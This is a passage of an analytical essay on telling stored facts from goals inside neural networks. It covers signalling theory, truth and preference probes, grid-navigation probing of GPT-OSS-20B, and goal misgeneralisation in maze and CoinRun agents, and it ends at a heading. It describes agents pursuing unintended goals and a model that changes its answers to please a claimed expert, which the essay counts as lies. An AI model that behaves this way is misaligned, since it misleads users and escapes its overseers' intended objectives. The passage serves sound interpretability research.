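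Suppose a main road is blocked on half of all days. A lookout raises a flag to warn a driver only on the days it is blocked, and the driver takes the side road only when the flag is up. If neither ever makes a mistake, the flag carries 1 bit about the road and 1 bit about the driver's route. A signal like this, which both describes and directs, is called a pushmi-pullyu.

Now suppose the driver, for private reasons, follows the flag only half the time and otherwise takes the main road. The flag still carries 1 bit about the road. The driver takes the side road on a quarter of all days, so the uncertainty about the route is 0.81 bits. The remaining uncertainty is zero when the flag is down and 1 bit when it is up, an average of 0.5 bits. The flag therefore carries 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits about the route.

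The lookout could have the discretion instead, while the driver always obeys the flag. She might leave the flag down on half the days when the road is blocked, because she can tell that workers will soon clear the road.

| Who has discretion | Bits about the road | Bits about the route |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1 |
| The driver | 1 | 0.31 |
| The lookout | 0.31 | 0.81 |

In the last row, 0.81 bits is full information about the route. The maximum is less than one bit because the driver takes the side road less often than the main one. The flag is more like a report when the driver decides and more like an order when the lookout does, which fits Lewis's suggestion. The results also explain why the signals in Huttegger's model carry full information about both the state and the act. Deliberation changes the amount of information only if it draws on something besides the state and the signal,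 and in his model the state alone determines the right act.

Zollman's game completely separates signals that describe from signals that direct. One sender guides two receivers. In one state the first should go left and the second right, and in the other state they should swap. The sender can give both receivers the same signal, which identifies the state, and let each work out which way to go. That signal carries 1 bit about the state but, averaged over the receivers, nothing about what its recipient will do. The sender can instead tell each receiver which way to go. That signal carries 1 bit about the act but nothing about the state unless we know who received it.

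Human languages often use grammar to mark the difference between describing and directing, as in "The door is closed" and "Close the door". In Chen's model, simulated players can learn to use a similar marker. The sender's message has two parts. Sometimes the message is enough to determine the right act, and sometimes the receiver also needs information that only it can see. The players can learn to use one part for content and the other to mark whether that content is enough to act on. The marker would work like the labels in Chalmers's imagined log. But only about a third of the runs that ended in perfect communication produced this arrangement. In the others, at least one part of the message had no meaning by itself, and the receiver had to read the two together. A trained network might also mix content and attitude this way, leaving no separate label for a researcher to find. Chen accepts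 that one could also read the marker as just another description of the situation.

Measures of information also leave out the possibility of error. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, distinguish a signal's informational content, which is how likely it makes each state of the world, from its functional content, which is the state that explains why sender and receiver keep using the signal. Their distinction shows that correlation alone can't account for error. They apply both ideas only to states of the world, so they don't offer a test for commands.

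In one of their examples, males make a costly display to attract females. High-quality males always display and low-quality males sometimes do, so half of all displays come from each kind. The informational content of a display is a 50 per cent chance that the male is high-quality, which is accurate whichever kind of male is displaying. To find the functional content, we compare what each side gets with what it would get without signals. Without signals, a female would refuse to mate, which is worth 1 to her. Mating is worth 2 with a high-quality male and 0 with a low-quality one, and females accept half of the males that display. After a display, a female therefore averages 1.5 if the male is high-quality and 0.5 if he is not. She does better than she would without signals only when the male is high-quality, so the functional content is "high-quality male", which is false when a low-quality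 male displays. A system's stored facts can also be false, so correlation alone cannot make a state a belief.

### From signals to the layers of a network

Signals can also pass between parts of a single organism. In *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, Martínez and Klein (2016) model pain as such a signal and argue that it mostly directs what the body does. We could similarly treat a neural network's earlier layers as the sender and its later layers as the receiver. For any activation, we could then measure how many bits it carries about some feature of the input and how many about the output.

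This test would work poorly on a whole layer. If all the information passes through the layer and later steps involve no chance, the layer completely determines the output, so it will always seem as directive as possible. We would have to test one component at a time and treat the others like the driver's private reasons.

Every useful activation has both causes and effects, and measuring how many bits it carries about each may not show whether it describes or directs. Suppose a thermostat's reading is 60 or 70 and its setting is 65 or 75, independently and with equal probability. The furnace runs when the setting is higher than the reading, which happens in three of the four combinations. The reading and the setting each carry 0.31 bits about the furnace. The reading also carries 1 bit about the room, but the setting carries 1 bit about where someone turned the dial, which is also a fact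 about the world.

Measuring outcomes works better than measuring acts. If the room has time to settle, its final temperature matches the setting, whatever the initial reading was. The setting therefore carries 1 bit about the final temperature and the initial reading carries none. An accurate forecast could also carry 1 bit about a later temperature without causing it, so we also need to intervene. If we overwrite the setting with 55, the room ends up at 55. If we overwrite the reading with 75 and hold it there, the furnace stays off and the room gets colder instead of reaching 75. Only the setting brings about what it represents, as Millikan's definition of a directive requires.

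This test can miss goals. A target built into the weights never varies, so it carries no information, and a researcher would have to find and change it before seeing any effect. Some goals are also impossible to achieve. Millikan notes that a desire to square the circle is still a desire.

### Objections to finding goals inside

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They examine a behavioural definition on which a system is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it is optimising some outcome. If a maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so we cannot distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one that is wandering. If there is cheese and a second mouse moves away from it, the first has to work out whether the second is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. When each mouse has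 to model the other's reasoning, the calculations quickly become impractical.

These cases show that we can learn little about a goal from some situations, but an experimenter can choose better ones, for example by putting the cheese back. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that a goal may exist even if it is hard to calculate.

Rajcic and Søgaard object to looking for goals inside a system. Two systems may pursue the same goal through quite different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. A goal may also depend partly on things outside the system. For example, a mouse could learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and gave their raw weights to a probe. The probe did no better than chance at identifying which task each network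 had learned.

The experiment is weak evidence against stored goals. Researchers usually probe the activations of one network, whereas this probe could work only if many separately trained networks shared a code. It is also a stretch to say that a network has a goal when it only sorts points into two groups. The yellow-seeking mouse is a better objection, but it mainly concerns what the goal is. If a state in the mouse's brain steers it towards yellow things, we can say the state directs its behaviour even if we disagree about whether the goal is cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in practice, and recommend watching how systems behave in realistic simulations. That would help, but an observer would still have to use behaviour to separate beliefs from goals.

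Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) are more hopeful about internal states. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they argue that language models meet five conditions philosophers have set for representation. In their view, the models have internal states that carry information about the world, affect what the models write, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and were shaped by some kind of selection. They count training as selection because it keeps weights that reduce prediction error, much as natural selection keeps traits that help an animal survive. They do not think it matters that mutations are random while training adjusts weights to lower error.

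A stored fact and a stored goal could each meet all five conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein recognise that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. They leave open whether language models have such dispositions, since small changes to a prompt can greatly change what a model does. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that the varied behaviour serves one steady goal, such as pleasing the user. Goldstein and Levinstein expect research on models' internals to help settle the question for those who think mental states are internal representations, because we have "perfect internal access" to these models and only limited evidence from their behaviour.

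Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that even perfect access may be neither necessary nor sufficient. Their main example is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. Because a mistake would be dangerous, a surgeon may accept that a patient is allergic to a drug without believing it. Both states can guide action, apply to many subjects and fit with the surgeon's other views. But a belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while an acceptance can vary with what is at stake. A probe that separates true statements from false ones would not show whether a model believes a statement or only accepts it.

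Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intentions. Williams noted that when a language model plans to end a line of verse with one word, another candidate can still influence how it writes the line. Williams took this as evidence that the model isn't really committed to the plan. But people with firm plans also keep a fallback in mind, so the same evidence fits both a model that is committed and one that isn't.

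They recommend starting with behaviour in many contexts, and borrow an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. Scientists had studied the fish's responses using signals that covered the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that prey produces a much narrower signal. They then tested narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

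This is a good argument for varying the situation, but researchers can do that while measuring activations. They could change the evidence for a claim and, separately, the consequences of being wrong about it. A state that changed with the evidence but not with the consequences would be more like a belief than an acceptance. Friedman and Duede do not reject work on internals, but they deny that it is the largest part of the explanation.

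Chalmers's position is compatible with much of this. Since he defines attitudes by their role in explaining what a system does, a claim that a network has a goal is already partly a claim about its behaviour. The remaining disagreement is mostly about where to start and how much internal evidence can add.

Friedman and Duede also discuss a condition on desires, drawn from Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, that requires both kinds of evidence. A system that desires an outcome should tend to act in ways that would bring it about if the system's beliefs were true. For example, an agent that wants to go to the beach should take the red bus when it believes the red bus goes there, and switch to the blue bus when it comes to believe the blue one does. If an internal state keeps the agent on the red bus in both cases, that state is not a desire to reach the beach.

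## What probes can and cannot read about goals

To test whether an internal state is a desire to reach the beach, a researcher first has to find a candidate state, usually with a probe. Probes have been fairly good at finding stored facts, but training one requires a set of correct answers, which is harder to get for goals.

### Training a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. They gave language models sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and recorded the activations at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer produces a list h of 4,096 activations there. A linear probe turns this list into a probability:

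P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here μ is the average of h over the training sentences, and w is a list of 4,096 weights. The dot means we multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are only two activations, which are (2, −1) after we subtract the average, and the probe's weights are (1, 0.5). The weighted sum is 1.5, so the probe gives the sentence a 0.82 probability of being true. If the sentence is false, training lowers the probe's first weight and raises its second, while the language model's weights stay fixed. Poulis and colleagues trained each probe on 70 per cent of the sentences and tested it on the rest.

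A probe may do well because it has learned the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to label words with one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe was right 97.2 per cent of the time, and a larger probe with a hidden layer 97.3 per cent. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence. ELMo could not have encoded these invented labels, so a probe could learn them only by memorising words. On this control task the linear probe scored 71.2 per cent and the larger one 92.8 per cent.

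Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Selectivity is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one, so the larger probe's score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Barez and colleagues note that when selectivity is low, we cannot tell whether a probe has exploited spurious features.

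A control task guards only against the shortcut it imitates. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has a single label in the control task, which therefore rewards pure memorisation. Researchers can instead design a control around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an internal state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe might detect only a state's position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes still beat the control probes by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

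### The missing labels

In the Othello experiment, researchers could label each set of activations by looking at the board. Chalmers points out that probing depends on this kind of ground truth. Probing suits belief-like attitudes, but it does not obviously extend to a network's goals, which the board does not show, unless we have independent information about what those goals are.

Labels for facts are imperfect too, because they record how the world is, not what the model believes. If a model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, that statement will be labeled false even though the model believes it. This does little harm as long as most of the model's beliefs are true. We have no similar reason to expect a system's goals to match anything we could look up. The obvious candidate is whatever training rewarded, but researchers are often trying to find out whether the system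 has acquired that goal.

Researchers use substitutes for a model's own goals, and the easiest is a goal given in the prompt. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) studies models that control robots. It uses probes to try to recover which object an instruction refers to, with 515 instructions across 256 scenes. Instructions that the probe decoded more accurately tended to have a higher success rate, although the paper notes that this does not establish causality. The probe's label is the object someone asked for, and a model can store that information without pursuing the goal.

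*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) gives an example of that gap. Its probe read a user's intent, such as whether they wanted an evaluation or recognition, from the activations of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The probe worked on phrasings absent from its training data, where a classifier given only the words scored 0.48. The model already represented this information before it was trained to follow instructions. Yet according to the paper's full title, models represent intent "more reliably than they act on it". So the user's goal is a stored fact in the model, and at best an unreliable guide to the model's own goal.

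Researchers can also use actions as a substitute for goal labels, by labeling activations with whatever the system did next and training a probe to predict it. But a rat that presses a lever out of habit and a rat that presses it because it wants the pellet would both receive the label "press". The probe might therefore detect a motor command that both rats need, instead of a goal.

The last common substitute is preference, which researchers measure by asking a model to choose between options. The label records the model's choice, which depends on its beliefs as well as its desires. The model might also choose what it expects the questioner to approve of.

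### A language model's map of a grid

Arghal and colleagues used the first two substitutes in their grid experiments. They prompted GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and from open rooms to mazes. At every step the model reasoned briefly and then chose up, down, left or right. A search algorithm computed the best moves for comparison.

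The researchers showed the model the whole grid because models did badly when part of it was hidden. Even GPT-5.1-Thinking backtracked needlessly and moved towards known dead ends, so a failure could have reflected either a lack of skill or the lack of a goal. With the full grid visible, 97 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

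To find out what information about the grid the model had encoded, the researchers recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. They trained a probe to use these activations and the coordinates of one cell to classify that cell as the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Applying the probe to every cell produces a map. On 11 by 11 grids, a non-linear probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units classified up to 75.7 per cent of cells correctly, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe.

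Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model encodes the grid non-linearly, but this comparison is poor evidence for it. A linear probe adds a contribution from the activations to one from the coordinates, so the effect of the coordinates cannot depend on the activations. Moving one cell to the right therefore changes the odds of "goal" against "open" by the same factor in every grid, and those odds are always highest at the same edge or corner. The probe would fail even if the activations encoded the goal's coordinates linearly. Training a separate linear probe for each cell would be a fairer test.

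The map probe also has no control task. The grids have walls around the edge, which make up 40 of the 121 cells in an 11 by 11 grid, so a probe could label those cells correctly from the coordinates and the grid's size alone. Training the same probe on activations from the wrong grids would show how much of the 75.7 per cent comes from such regularities.

The results for the goal square are more convincing because its position varies. The probe recovered between 83 and 99 per cent of goal squares, depending on the size of the grid, but it also marked many neighbouring squares as the goal. The square the probe marked as most likely was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids.

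After the model had reasoned, the map's overall accuracy fell from about 75 to 60 per cent, and the probe located the agent and the goal less accurately. The researchers suggest that the activations now had more to do with choosing the next move. This is plausible, but the probe read only three tokens (the units of text a model processes) at the end of the prompt or the reasoning, so the map might still have been available at other tokens.

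### Wrong beliefs or a different goal?

A map of this kind could help explain the model's mistakes. If the model represents the goal as further left than it is, a wrong turn to the left may be a sensible way to pursue the goal. Arghal and colleagues therefore compared the model's moves with the best moves on each decoded map, and found that 82.5 per cent were optimal. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded map, ranging from 37.4 per cent in the densest mazes to 88.4 per cent in grids with few obstacles. They conclude that many failures came from inaccurate representations of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

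The method is good, but the numbers need some caution. About 87 per cent of the moves suited the real grid, a higher share than suited the decoded map. When a move was wrong for the decoded map, it was still right for the real grid 61 to 87 per cent of the time, depending on the grid's size. Many errors in the map therefore probably came from the probe, not the model.

Using a probe to explain the model's moves may also be partly circular. When the model is about to go up, the goal is usually above it, so a probe trained to locate the goal could rely on the planned move. If the model went up by mistake, the probe would tend to place the goal too high, and the mistake would look like a reasonable response to a false belief.

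The activations contain some information about coming moves. The researchers trained a small transformer to predict the agent's next ten moves from them, all at once, so that it could not guess later moves from its earlier predictions. This plan decoder got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time using activations from before the model reasoned, and 66.5 per cent using those from after. For sequences of five moves or more, it did better with the activations from before reasoning, getting 7.3 per cent of five-move sequences entirely correct.

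Random guessing would be right for 25 per cent of single moves and 0.1 per cent of five-move sequences. This is a weak baseline, because an agent heading somewhere often continues in the same direction and rarely turns back. Larger decoders did not consistently do better than smaller ones, which is some evidence that the decoder was not solving the maze itself.

To test whether the model used this information, the researchers copied activations from one run into another, a method called patching. They used pairs of grids in which moving the agent or the goal changed the best move. Copying activations at any one of three layers never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while copying them at every layer always did. But replacing all the activations for the text of a grid is close to showing the model the other grid, so the second result does not help much to locate what the model uses.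 The single-layer result leaves open whether the blurred map affects the model's choices at all. The same information may also be spread over several layers, as Arghal and colleagues suggest.

The probes in this study mostly found stored facts, including the position of the goal square. The plan decoder comes closer to reading a goal, but a collection of habits could produce equally predictable moves.

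The comparison with decoded maps depends on what the agent wants, which the researchers had to assume. They calculated the best moves for an agent trying to reach the goal square by the shortest route. If the agent also wanted something else, the researchers would count its detours as errors and look for a false belief to explain them.

When a door blocked the route and the model needed a key to open it, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But the key also attracted it in grids without a door, where the key had no use. In another grid, with two equally short routes, the model took the route with a useless key in 67.3 per cent of runs. That suggests a bias if it would otherwise have used the routes about equally. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key, in 71.4 per cent of runs compared with 75.5. These are the study's most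 direct results about a possible goal other than the assigned one, and they come from behaviour, not probes.

Researchers could learn more from probes if they kept the grid the same and changed the instruction from reaching the goal square to avoiding it. A state that encodes the square's location should stay the same, while one that directs the agent towards the square should change. A state that only records the instruction would also change, so researchers would still need to intervene on the state and see where the agent went.

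### Probes for preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer. The 500 outcomes included "You receive a kayak" and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. For each model, they gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit the answers as well as possible:

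P(x preferred to y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the average utilities differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should prefer the outcome with the higher average utility 84 per cent of the time. The variances allow for a model whose answers to the same question vary.

Mazeika and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict these utilities from a model's activations when it read a single outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The researchers take this as evidence that the models internally represent utility and have value systems of their own.

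The result supports the first claim better than the second. A model that knows people dread asteroid impacts could use that knowledge to answer the question, regardless of how it would act as an agent. *Representation Engineering* (2023) had already found that high-utility and low-utility scenarios separate in a model's activations, and it treated this as part of judging accurately which situation "would be preferred", which is a factual ability. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. This shows some consistency between kinds of question, but it doesn't test how the models would act.

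In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. They fitted utilities for 6,000 tasks to these choices and trained linear probes to predict the utilities, using most of the tasks. On new tasks, the probes' predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B.

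*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same project, explains how such a probe could succeed without finding a preference. If a model likes maths, a probe that detects maths problems will predict many of its choices. The researchers therefore tested probes on topics they had not been trained on. The correlation was 0.82, compared with 0.35 for a probe that used a separate model's summary of each task's text. A probe on Gemma before its assistant training still reached 0.63, although it is unclear whether such a model has preferences of its own. It might have complex descriptive features that correlate with value, much as an animal could represent that an action leads to food without that representation being a desire for food.

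A stronger test keeps the task the same and changes what the model prefers. When Gilg and colleagues told a model that it adored cheese, it chose tasks about cheese more often, and the probe's scores for those tasks rose too. Under Gemma's normal assistant persona, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than harmless versions on the same topics. When the prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, the probe scored the harmful tasks 1.15 points higher. A probe on a separate text-encoding model scored the harmful tasks lower under both personas, so encoding the conversation's text did not seem to be enough to produce the reversal.

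The researchers then added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The probability that Gemma would choose the first task ranged from about 1 per cent to 99 per cent, depending on the strength and sign of the change. A random direction had no effect. In Qwen, the probe's direction predicted choices well but had no comparable effect on them.

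The Gemma result is much better evidence of a goal-like state than a correlation would be, because the intervention changed which action the model chose. A false belief about which task the user wanted could also have changed the choice. But steering sometimes made the model choose against its persona's instructions, which counts against the explanation that the direction represents what the prompt asks for. Even so, a preference between two offered tasks is less than a goal, and the experiment does not show that the model would take steps to obtain a task it liked if nobody offered it.

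### How truth and preference probes transfer

Probes for truth have better labels, but they often fail outside the conditions they were trained in. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always ranks the false statement higher scores 0.

Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on similar statements from the fourth layer of Llama-3.1-8B onward. Up to about the tenth layer, the same probes scored close to 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They may have been detecting whether the city and the country belonged together. This problem disappeared in the middle layers, but others remained. A probe trained on claims about how many of two listed cities were in a country did little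 better than chance on lists of five. Asking the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just presenting it, also changed the direction the probes found.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, including scientific facts, logic and events in fiction. The probes failed on answers that Llama-3.3-70B had changed after a user who claimed to be an expert, sometimes with a PhD, stated a different one. The researchers count these changes as lies told to please the user. But a model might sincerely defer to an expert, in which case the label would be wrong about its belief. A probe trained on all the kinds of example together did separate the answers counted as lies from the others, so the activations contained some usable difference.

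The table compares these results with those for preference. Truth scores are AUROCs and preference scores are correlations, where 0 means no relation, so the two scales are not interchangeable.

| Probe | New setting | Usual score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (Poulis and colleagues) | Negated statements, early layers | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Truth (Poulis and colleagues) | Lists of five cities instead of two | Near 1 | 0.57 |
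| Truth (Ying and colleagues) | Answers changed to please a user | Above 0.95 | About 0.55 |
| Preference in Gemma (Gilg and colleagues) | A topic absent from training | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Preference in Gemma (Gilg and colleagues) | An evil persona in the prompt | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| Preference in Qwen (Gilg and colleagues) | A version fine-tuned to be a sadist | 0.94 | About 0 |

Both kinds of probe work fairly well on a new subject but poorly after some changes in the model's situation or character. The evil persona's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, so even the score of 0.24 shows that the probe had picked up something the two characters shared.

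A failed truth probe is easier to detect than a failed preference probe. Paris is in France whatever character a model is playing, so a truth probe is unreliable if its output on that fact changes with the character. A model's preferences may really change with the character, and Gilg and colleagues could check their probe only by collecting more choices. If a model chose insincerely throughout, the labels for both training and testing would be wrong. The lack of transfer to the fine-tuned sadist gives reason to doubt that researchers could solve this by training a probe where a model's choices are sincere and applying it where they are not.

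A probe that reads a property well may also be a poor guide to what the model uses. When Ying and colleagues steered a model along directions specific to one kind of truth, it became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but steering along the direction that could be used to read every kind of truth made its performance slightly worse.

Truth and preference probes may not detect separate things. Gilg and colleagues trained a preference probe only on choices between tasks, but it also scored true and false statements differently, with averages almost two standard deviations apart in Gemma. The researchers had asked the model to say each statement or presented it as the model's own answer, so the probe may have detected that the assistant prefers saying true things. But they also cite a 2025 study by Yi-Long Lu and colleagues, who found a single "Valence-Assent Axis"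 in another model that controlled its judgments of both value and truth. If a model uses one direction to mark statements as true and outcomes as good, a high score for "the door is open" could reflect either a stored fact that the door is open or a goal of having it open.

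## Goal misgeneralisation and the maze-solving network

A researcher who trains a preference probe on a language model has no independent record of what the model prefers. Reinforcement-learning agents can be easier to study because their designers know exactly what training rewarded and can sometimes watch the agents do something other than what was rewarded.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. If the agent just gets stuck, the failure is one of capability. An agent that exploits a badly chosen reward scores highly on it, but an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly, even if the reward is exactly what the designer intended.

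### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues used simple video games that generate new levels, so agents could not succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

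In the maze game, a mouse looks for cheese, which was always in the top-right corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. The researchers also trained mice with the cheese placed anywhere in a top-right region of up to 16 by 16 squares. Mice trained with larger regions did better, but they still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

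In a second maze, a yellow line replaced the cheese. After training, the agent had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, excluding mazes where the red line was in the way.

In the last game, the agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

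Langosco and colleagues also tried to measure whether a path is goal-directed by comparing two explanations of simulated paths through a 20 by 20 grid. In one, the traveller is an agent trying to reach some square. In the other, it is a device that applies a fixed rule to whatever is in front of it. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position were roughly eight million times as probable under the agent explanation as under the other. For a traveller that had memorised one route and otherwise moved at random, they calculated only a 7 per cent probability that it was an agent.

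This method distinguishes an agent that competently heads for the wrong square from one that is incompetent. However, the candidate agents differ only in which square they are trying to reach. The candidates don't include an agent that wants the real goal but is mistaken about where it is, so the method has to treat such an agent as having a different goal.

### Wanting the corner or expecting the cheese

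A mouse that heads for the corner may want to be in the corner, or it may want the cheese and expect to find it there. During training, the mouse was rewarded for reaching the cheese, which was always in the corner, so either combination of goal and belief would have produced the same moves and the same reward. The identifiability problem therefore affects both what the agent learns and what an observer can infer about it.

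In the test mazes, a mouse that doesn't go to the cheese may still want it, even though the cheese is in plain view. A network that has only found cheese in the corner may not recognise it elsewhere, or may rely more on where the cheese was in training than on what the image shows.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a kind of agent in which these faults would be in different places. PlaNet, a planning agent from 2018, works like the model-based agent in the bus task. It has a transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), which predicts the next state from the last state and action, and a separate reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), which predicts the reward in each state.

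Suppose we built a mouse this way, and its transition model wrongly predicted that cheese would be in the corner. Correcting that model would send the mouse to the real cheese. If its reward model instead gave a high score to the corner itself, a better transition model would only help the mouse reach the corner faster. That high score would also be a false prediction, but it would work as part of a goal, like the bus agent's reward function.

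CoinRun provides a real example of a false prediction that does not explain the agent's behaviour. Training used an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which predicts future reward and helps adjust the actor. The researchers compared the critic's predictions for images with and without a coin. The critic predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers then let the agent walk through the wall at the end, the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but the actor carried on through it in all 114 cases.

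An actor that wanted the coin and expected to find it at the wall should have stopped there or turned back. This actor may have had the goal of getting as far right as possible, or only a habit of moving right.

### How the maze network chooses

The maze network has no separate reward model to inspect. It takes in a picture of the maze and outputs a probability for each move. In 2023, Mini and colleagues studied a version that Langosco's team had trained with the cheese placed anywhere in the top-right five-by-five block of squares. They believed they were the first to locate representations of a goal inside a trained network of this kind.

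They began with behaviour. From 10,000 mazes, they kept 5,239 in which the cheese was outside its training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point, which they called the decision square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three features of the maze was right 82.4 per cent of the time:

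- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The network was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increased. The distance from the corner mattered most. Leaving it out reduced accuracy to 75.9 per cent, while leaving out either of the other distances reduced it by less than one percentage point.

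Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals and that the context determines which one. But the most important feature also fits a false belief. A network that expects cheese near the corner might give more weight to a sighting there than to one far away. The number of steps to the cheese is harder to explain as a false belief, because a long walk makes the cheese less worth fetching but no less likely to be there. The researchers show two mazes that have the same straight-line distances and differ only in the length of the walk. The network is far less likely to go for the cheese when the walk is longer.

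### The channels that track the cheese

Eleven of the 128 channels about halfway through the network track the cheese. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues picked them by eye, because these channels' positive activations appear where the cheese is.

To test what these channels do, the researchers patched the channels from one maze into another, in 200 mazes. The swap changed the network's most likely move at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the network's choice mostly through the cheese's location, though they seem to carry some other information too.

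The result is weaker when averaged over all the open squares of 30 mazes. The swap changed move probabilities by an average of 1.26 per cent when the cheese could be anywhere and 0.88 per cent when it was in the same place. Swapping eleven other channels changed them by 0.5 to 0.6 per cent. Small averages are unsurprising because at many squares the network would make the same move wherever the cheese was, but the researchers had expected a clearer difference.

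The swaps support the view that the channels store a fact about where the cheese is. Much as it does with real cheese, the mouse went to the copied location if that was near the top-right region, and usually headed for the corner if it was far away. If the channels had contained the network's overriding goal, moving that goal should have redirected the mouse even when the new location was far away. Some later part of the calculation still seems to determine whether the mouse pursues the cheese.

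The researchers next changed a single activation. They set one value in channel 55 to 5.5, at the point on the grid that matched a square of their choice. The network often went towards that square, sometimes ignoring real cheese. To measure the effect, they took the probabilities p that the network gave to each of the n moves on the direct route and calculated

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13 by 13 mazes with no cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average probability of 0.647 for each move along the route to the chosen square, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. If every move had a probability of 0.695, the network would follow a ten-move route without a wrong turn only about 3 per cent of the time. Squares close to the usual route to the corner were much easier to target than others. Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than any of the edits, so other parts of the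 network must also track the cheese.

Mini and colleagues describe such edits as changing the network's goal, but an edit that falsely told the network where the cheese was could move the mouse in the same way. With the thermostat, we could identify the goal by overwriting a number and checking whether the room came to match it. With the maze network, the result of that test depends on what we think the edited activation represents. The world comes to match the activation if it represents the mouse being at a certain square, but not if it represents cheese being there, because no cheese appears.

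The activation may also store both a fact and a goal. As far as anyone has shown, the network uses the cheese's location only to decide whether to go there, so Millikan might treat the activation as both a description and a directive, like the honeybee's mark on its inner map.

### Adding and subtracting runs

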